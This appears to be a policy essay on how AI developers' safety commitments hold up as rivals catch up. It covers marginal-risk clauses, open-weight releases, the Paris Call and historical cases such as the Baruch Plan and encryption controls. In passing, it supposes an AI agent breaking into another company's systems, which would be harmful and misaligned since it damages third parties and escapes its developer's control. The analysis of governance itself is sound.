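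At first, Anthropic did not accept the danger of other companies' language models as a reason to relax its own safeguards. A footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to relax them if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The company also promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

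By May 2025 Anthropic had changed its position. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

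OpenAI had added a similar clause a month earlier, and Fortune (2025) immediately reported criticism of it. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards for a High or Critical capability once it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on Californian and European legal requirements, in which it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

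The requirement to remain more protective than the rival would matter if the rival had decent safeguards, but it means little if the rival publishes weights, because users can then remove any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. Almost any restriction would be more protective than that. In practice, the main constraint is OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk.

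Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions when the company doesn't invoke the marginal-risk clause. Its safety advisers consider the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when they decide whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. Only the marginal-risk clause of the framework requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment, so outsiders might not learn that a rival's model had affected an ordinary decision.

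Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known kinds of biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now, which is firmer than the 2025 footnote. But it no longer promises to follow its industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

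An appendix commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Roughly, a highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one that dramatically speeds up AI progress. A model that is very good at hacking but does neither wouldn't qualify.

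Neither situation covers a world in which several developers have such models and one of them is careless. This gap matters because even if each of 20 competitors independently had a 95% chance of having strong protections, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them did. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to.

### Whether such clauses are honest or unravel

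The best argument for a marginal-risk clause is that a company would probably loosen its safeguards in response to rivals whether or not it had written one. A public clause tells customers, employees and governments in advance what to expect. It can also impose duties, such as announcing the change, that a company could avoid by dropping its safeguards quietly. A promise to hold back indefinitely, whatever rivals release, may not be credible, and anyone who relies on it will plan badly.

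Some safeguards also lose their purpose. Once anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of exploit, a filter that blocks the same exploit in a closed model mostly inconveniences honest security teams. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open-weight models, recommending intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. But it finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and warns that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow.

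Critics worry that the effects of these clauses compound. If ten companies release models in turn and each raises the total risk by only 5%, together they raise it by 63%, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A clause that applies when a rival is merely about to pass a threshold is worse, because two companies could each relax their safeguards, expecting the other to pass it.

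As the number of developers grows, it becomes more likely that one of them will trigger an exception in a company's commitment. An exception that seemed unlikely to apply when the company wrote it can become the normal case without any change to the text.

Changing a commitment has its own drawbacks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The rewrite may also have effects beyond Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that voluntary frameworks like this one served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, and legislators who copy a company's framework may include its exceptions.

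So far there is little sign that developers are abandoning their commitments. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. In October, at least a month after the public could download GLM-5.3, Anthropic's safeguards still blocked ordinary users from hacking tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI also still require security teams to register for their strongest hacking models. But only a few months have passed, and as far as outsiders can tell, neither company has yet lost many customers to a rival with weaker safeguards.

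A better clause would apply only to commitments to withhold a capability. A company could stop refusing a request once a public model reliably fulfils it, but would keep its commitments on testing, incident reports and the security of its newest models. The clause should also measure risk against what was possible at a fixed date, so that ten small increases in risk count as one large one. Anthropic already does something like this for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, where it asks what a team could achieve with only the best AI models of 2023. Someone outside the company should confirm that the rival's model is comparable, since a company that wants to release its own has a reason to conclude that it is.

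### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's missing data

The weakest-link calculation is too pessimistic if norms spread along with capabilities, because newcomers would then behave more like the first developers. Two Chinese releases in the second half of 2026 are a small test of whether norms spread this way.

Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. For GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. That was a real change in two months, which Z.ai attributed to the model's hacking ability. But the delay gave defenders only about a tenth of the head start they got from Project Glasswing. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, apparently before the two weeks were over.

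Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precaution with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer of open weights can't impose those requirements, so it can only delay the release, change the model or not publish it.

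AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while trying to preserve general coding skill. On Moonshot's own unpublished test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

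The released model failed about twice as often, so the difference is large when measured by failures. But according to Constantin, the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3% on the same test. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have published. AISI later found the released model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. Someone with the weights and suitable data could probably train some of the missing skill back in.

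Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". "Frontier" here could mean the best model of any kind or the best model that anyone can download. The scores fit the second meaning. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have set a new record for open models, while the released version did not. Under either meaning, the promise works like a marginal-risk clause. It permits more each time a rival publishes something stronger, and it wouldn't prevent several companies from reaching the same dangerous level together.

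Norms may not be the only explanation. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot would have made most of its training decisions before the draft appeared, but it may have known what was coming. It was also under pressure from the US government, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Fear of new rules could produce the same behaviour as a sincere norm, and might last longer if the rules are adopted.

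The two cases show that developers close behind the frontier now feel they have to do something about hacking before they publish, but not yet that any would refuse to publish. If Moonshot published its test, or let AISI run the unfiltered version, others could check how much the filtering achieved.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

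These absences would ruin an agreement to withhold a capability, but they matter much less here because the promises concern the signatories' own conduct. If OpenAI finds that one of its agents broke into another company's systems and alerts the other signatories, they can check for the same problem in their own models whether or not Google takes part. More signatories would make the alerts more useful, but the arrangement doesn't need every developer to sign.

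The Paris Call is weakly worded. It lets each company decide when outside testing is appropriate, so a company can hardly break its promise, and outsiders learn very little when it keeps it. A deadline for incident alerts, such as 72 hours, and a list of the abilities that always require outside testing would both be easy to add and check. Without such details, compliance depends on goodwill and, to a lesser extent, on customers and governments that might be embarrassed to deal with a company that ignored the call.

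An agreement among companies on whom to call and what to report could be a useful start. It would help them exchange warnings more quickly in an emergency, and it would still work if the number of developers grew from 10 to 50.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Three weeks later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a much more ambitious proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the leading laboratories to agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text.

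This is a promise to withhold the newest models rather than a fixed capability, which makes it more likely to hold. Only a few companies can train such models, so the relevant figure is closer to the 86% for three developers than to the 36% for 20. The promise would also rest on reciprocity, which works best in small groups. Anthropic's policy already commits it to delaying its most capable models if every competitor with such a model has strong protections, so a convincing agreement could trigger that commitment.

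Kaplan, of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's figures on the measure and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that a laboratory could easily game it, and that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models support the first point, since a limit on loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from the much more capable o3.

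The possibility of gaming is especially damaging to an agreement that depends on reciprocity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, and a company that improved its models in ways the measure missed would be hiding capabilities in this sense. Its rivals would suspect this and might do the same. A set of private tests, run by an institute such as AISI and changed often, would be harder to game than any single number, though slower and more expensive.

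If three leaders stopped at a capability limit and nobody else did, the best open-weight developers would reach it in perhaps six to eight months, judging by the current lag in general ability. Going past it might take them longer, because they would have no stronger model to copy. The leaders could use that time to improve their safeguards, but would then need either a wider agreement or permission to go past the limit themselves.

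A wider agreement would have to deal with open weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't show that its safeguards will stay in place. It could join only by keeping models above the limit closed, or by showing that they are safe without safeguards. Moonshot and Z.ai gain users by publishing weights, so they would need something in return, perhaps access to chips or a government requirement that all their domestic rivals do the same.

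The laboratories would also have to decide who judges whether safeguards are adequate. If each laboratory judged its own, the most optimistic one would pass the limit first, as in the unilateralist's curse. Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues also describe, because the most pessimistic laboratory could block a safe step. A single outside body would avoid both biases, but if it made a mistake, every laboratory would make the same one.

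## How earlier commitments fared when a technological lead ended

AI developers have had less than a year to learn which of their commitments last once rivals catch up. The records for nuclear weapons, encryption software and genetic engineering are much longer. In each case, a small group had the technology first, tried to set terms for its use and then lost its lead.

### The American nuclear monopoly

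The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. In September 1944, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had told the government that other countries could catch up within four years. But most officials expected a longer lead (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and couldn't make good use of poorer ore. The United States was also secretly trying to gain control of the world's high-grade deposits. Officials who thought they had a decade saw little reason to give up their advantage quickly.

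The most detailed proposal for sharing control came in March 1946 from a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, so it proposed that a United Nations authority own all uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" uranium, which the committee wrongly believed nobody could use in a weapon.

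In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and that punishment might include an atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with all atomic weapons destroyed within three months. It also wanted to keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

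Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, had explained that summer that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both first. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and disputes over Europe and Iran were destroying what trust remained.

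The failure of the Baruch Plan weakens the case for negotiating while ahead. A country that is ahead has influence, but it is also tempted to offer terms its rival can't accept. Zaidi and Dafoe include equal military power among the changes they think might have made a deal possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, cites a similar conclusion by Boudreaux, that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Barnett expects AI agreements to get harder as more countries develop the technology. That may be true, but an agreement with one close rival could get easier once that rival has caught up.

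Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war as part of a plan for world peace. They too argued that it would soon be too late to act. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where to aim them, and its public was tired of fighting.

### Controls that came after others had the bomb

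Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The UN commission that had debated the Baruch Plan dissolved in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, more than 20 years after the American monopoly ended. The five countries that had already tested weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and to accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1974 India, which had not joined, exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions.

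President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and then joined. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet protection instead.

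Much of this control depends on fissile material. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. Even a country that knows exactly how to build a bomb needs more material for each one. Inspectors can measure the material, and exporters can refuse to sell the equipment. The need for material did little to stop the Soviet Union, which found enough uranium despite the American attempt to corner the supply, but it was a serious obstacle for countries that relied on imports. Someone who copies a model's weights needs no such material, however many copies they make. Toner's thought experiment, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, describes how nuclear controls would fail if they faced the same problem.

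### Horowitz and Kahn's objection

In a 2025 AI Frontiers essay arguing against comparing AI to nuclear technology, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies have strong incentives to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn expect export controls to gain governments some time, so the controls' value depends largely on how governments use it.

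They also point out that broad restrictions on AI would sacrifice much more than restrictions on nuclear power, because AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position.

The argument about chips is convincing for a fixed capability but weaker for the newest models, which still take very large clusters to train. The argument about gradual value is less reassuring than it sounds, because an old model, like an old bomb, is good enough for some attacks.

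Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries already have. Such bodies suit promises about testing and safe conduct, but they would do little about criminals who have no interest in meeting a standard.

### Encryption export controls

The American lead in encryption came from selling most of the world's software, since the important methods were already public. The US government published an encryption standard in 1977, and academics published the techniques that now protect online payments. The National Security Agency (NSA) hoped for legal limits on such research but got only a proposal that authors voluntarily send it their papers, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). The NSA had more success with export rules, because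 American companies earned much of their income abroad.

The strength of well-designed encryption depends on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. Under a deal made in 1992, companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key.

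In 1991 the group of Western countries that coordinated export controls decided to exempt mass-market encryption software, but the United States kept separate rules, as Koops notes in *Crypto Law Survey*. Philip Zimmermann, the programmer whom the government investigated, wrote an email encryption program with much longer keys than the rules allowed. MIT Press then published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and officials didn't challenge it.

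By 1999 foreign customers had many alternatives to American encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries 18 months earlier. At least 167 used algorithms that allow longer keys than the 56-bit American standard. An industry group helped pay for the survey, and the count doesn't show how many people used the products. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised.

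American companies lost business because of the delay. The German company Brokat, for example, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues reported that Brokat had grown from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years and had half the European internet banking market. Encryption made up at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so its American competitors lost far more than encryption sales.

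Americans also got weaker security. Separate domestic and foreign versions were expensive to make and had to work together, so companies often sold everyone the weaker product. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could use to break into supposedly secure connections.

The delay probably helped intelligence agencies. An interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message, and Diffie and Landau explain that even weak encryption would have made that decision much harder if a few percent of the world's messages had used it. In 2000 encryption still protected only a tiny share of communications. Diffie and Landau attribute this partly to technical difficulty and weak demand, not only to the export rules. The public can't judge how valuable the intercepted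 messages were. Both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports.

Officials tried to replace the temporary advantage with a permanent one. In 1993 the government proposed a stronger algorithm with a trap door that would let it read messages, but few customers wanted it. In January 2000 the government gave up most of the export restrictions. It kept a technical review before sale, reports after export, and licensing that let officials review sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Diffie and Landau argue in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the more liberal policy survived the terrorist attacks of 2001. By 2016 people worldwide could buy encryption products or download them free, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar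 (2016) observe in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA techniques join genetic material from different organisms. The first experiments took place in a few laboratories, several of them at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria resistance to drugs they did not already resist, or that would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

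The pause in recombinant DNA research was short. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work safely. They agreed that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Voluntary restraint had weakened in less than two years, even though most of the researchers knew one another.

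NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) made compliance a condition of funding, where it had previously depended on goodwill. They covered research that NIH supported, which was most of the work in the United States, and other federal research agencies soon adopted the same rules. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them too, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

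Researchers funded by NIH did not always follow its rules. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory kept studying the results for weeks after learning of the breach, though it eventually destroyed them. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites an observer in a neighbouring laboratory who found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech, founded in 1976, found a legal way around the rules. The rules restricted cloning natural human genes, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene and won the race to clone it.

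Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, says the federal guidelines did not constrain private companies, because those companies received no federal grants. The National Library of Medicine says instead that federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply. Scheffler's account is more convincing. Fredrickson says only that the agencies' efforts were helpful in exploring an alternative to a law, and the guidelines as printed in the Federal Register (1994) still had a separate section on voluntary compliance. Companies may have followed the guidelines anyway. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* says they influenced private research.

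Towns had more power over companies than NIH did. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, used its public health powers to halt the research for three months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel, which included clerical workers and physicians, recommended rules stricter than NIH's. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules, mostly in response to commercial work, which soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. Scheffler found that companies came to want such rules because a company that met them could build a laboratory without fearing a sudden local ban. This also made the project easier to finance.

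Meanwhile NIH loosened the federal rules because the experiments looked safer than scientists had feared. The 1979 revision exempted many experiments. A year later NIH lowered the containment requirements for some work with a bacterial strain used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). If the experiments had proved dangerous, NIH would have had to keep its rules strict while a profitable industry grew outside its control, and nobody knows whether it could have done so.

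### What the lasting commitments had in common

The commitments that lasted gave newcomers a practical reason to comply. The table compares what newcomers needed with what compliance brought.

| Commitment | What newcomers needed from others | What compliance brought | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Little, since the Soviet Union could build its own bomb | Early loss of secrets, with American disarmament only later | Never took effect |
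| Non-Proliferation Treaty and supplier rules | Fissile material or the equipment to make it | Civilian nuclear technology | Most countries still comply |
| Encryption export controls | Little, since the methods were public | Lost sales | Mostly ended in 2000 |
| NIH guidelines | Federal grants, which companies could do without | Research funding | Lasted, with looser rules |
| Local rules around Boston | Permission to build and operate | Protection from a sudden ban | Spread to ninety communities |

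In the earlier classification of commitments, the treaty rests on law, reciprocity and a physical fact, while the scientists' pause rested on goodwill. Rules that people could revise also did better. NIH's first guidelines needed changes within six months but included no procedure for making them, and the revision took until 1979. The new version had such a procedure and allowed for the rules' eventual removal. Export officials kept a 40-bit limit while computers got faster, much as European officials have kept a fixed compute threshold.

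Surprisingly, the treaty and most of the local rules came after the first group had lost its lead, so commitments made after the early period can still work. But latecomers still needed materials for nuclear technology and buildings for biotechnology. A published AI model is closer to encryption software, because someone who has a copy needs nothing further from its developer. Rules on large data centres could still work later, though, since new frontier developers will need land, power and chips.

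### How far three cases can support a general claim

The treaty disproves the claim that control always ends when a monopoly does, and the Baruch Plan disproves the claim that a leader can always get an agreement by acting early. But three cases can't show how often a commitment will last or which feature matters most. The lasting commitments had both a bottleneck and a benefit for those who complied, so the cases can't separate their effects.

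These cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the rich nuclear history is in one sense a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the result. They also list important differences from AI. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI, and people had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before negotiations began.

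Recombinant DNA proved safer than its inventors feared, and the spread of encryption protected far more people than it endangered, so ending the restrictions on both was mostly beneficial. The spread of a model that can build exploits without human help would be less clearly beneficial.

A better test would be to choose many technologies before looking at how their controls turned out. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest studying several more cases, including the naval treaties of the 1920s, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons and the 1932 attempt to control military aviation.
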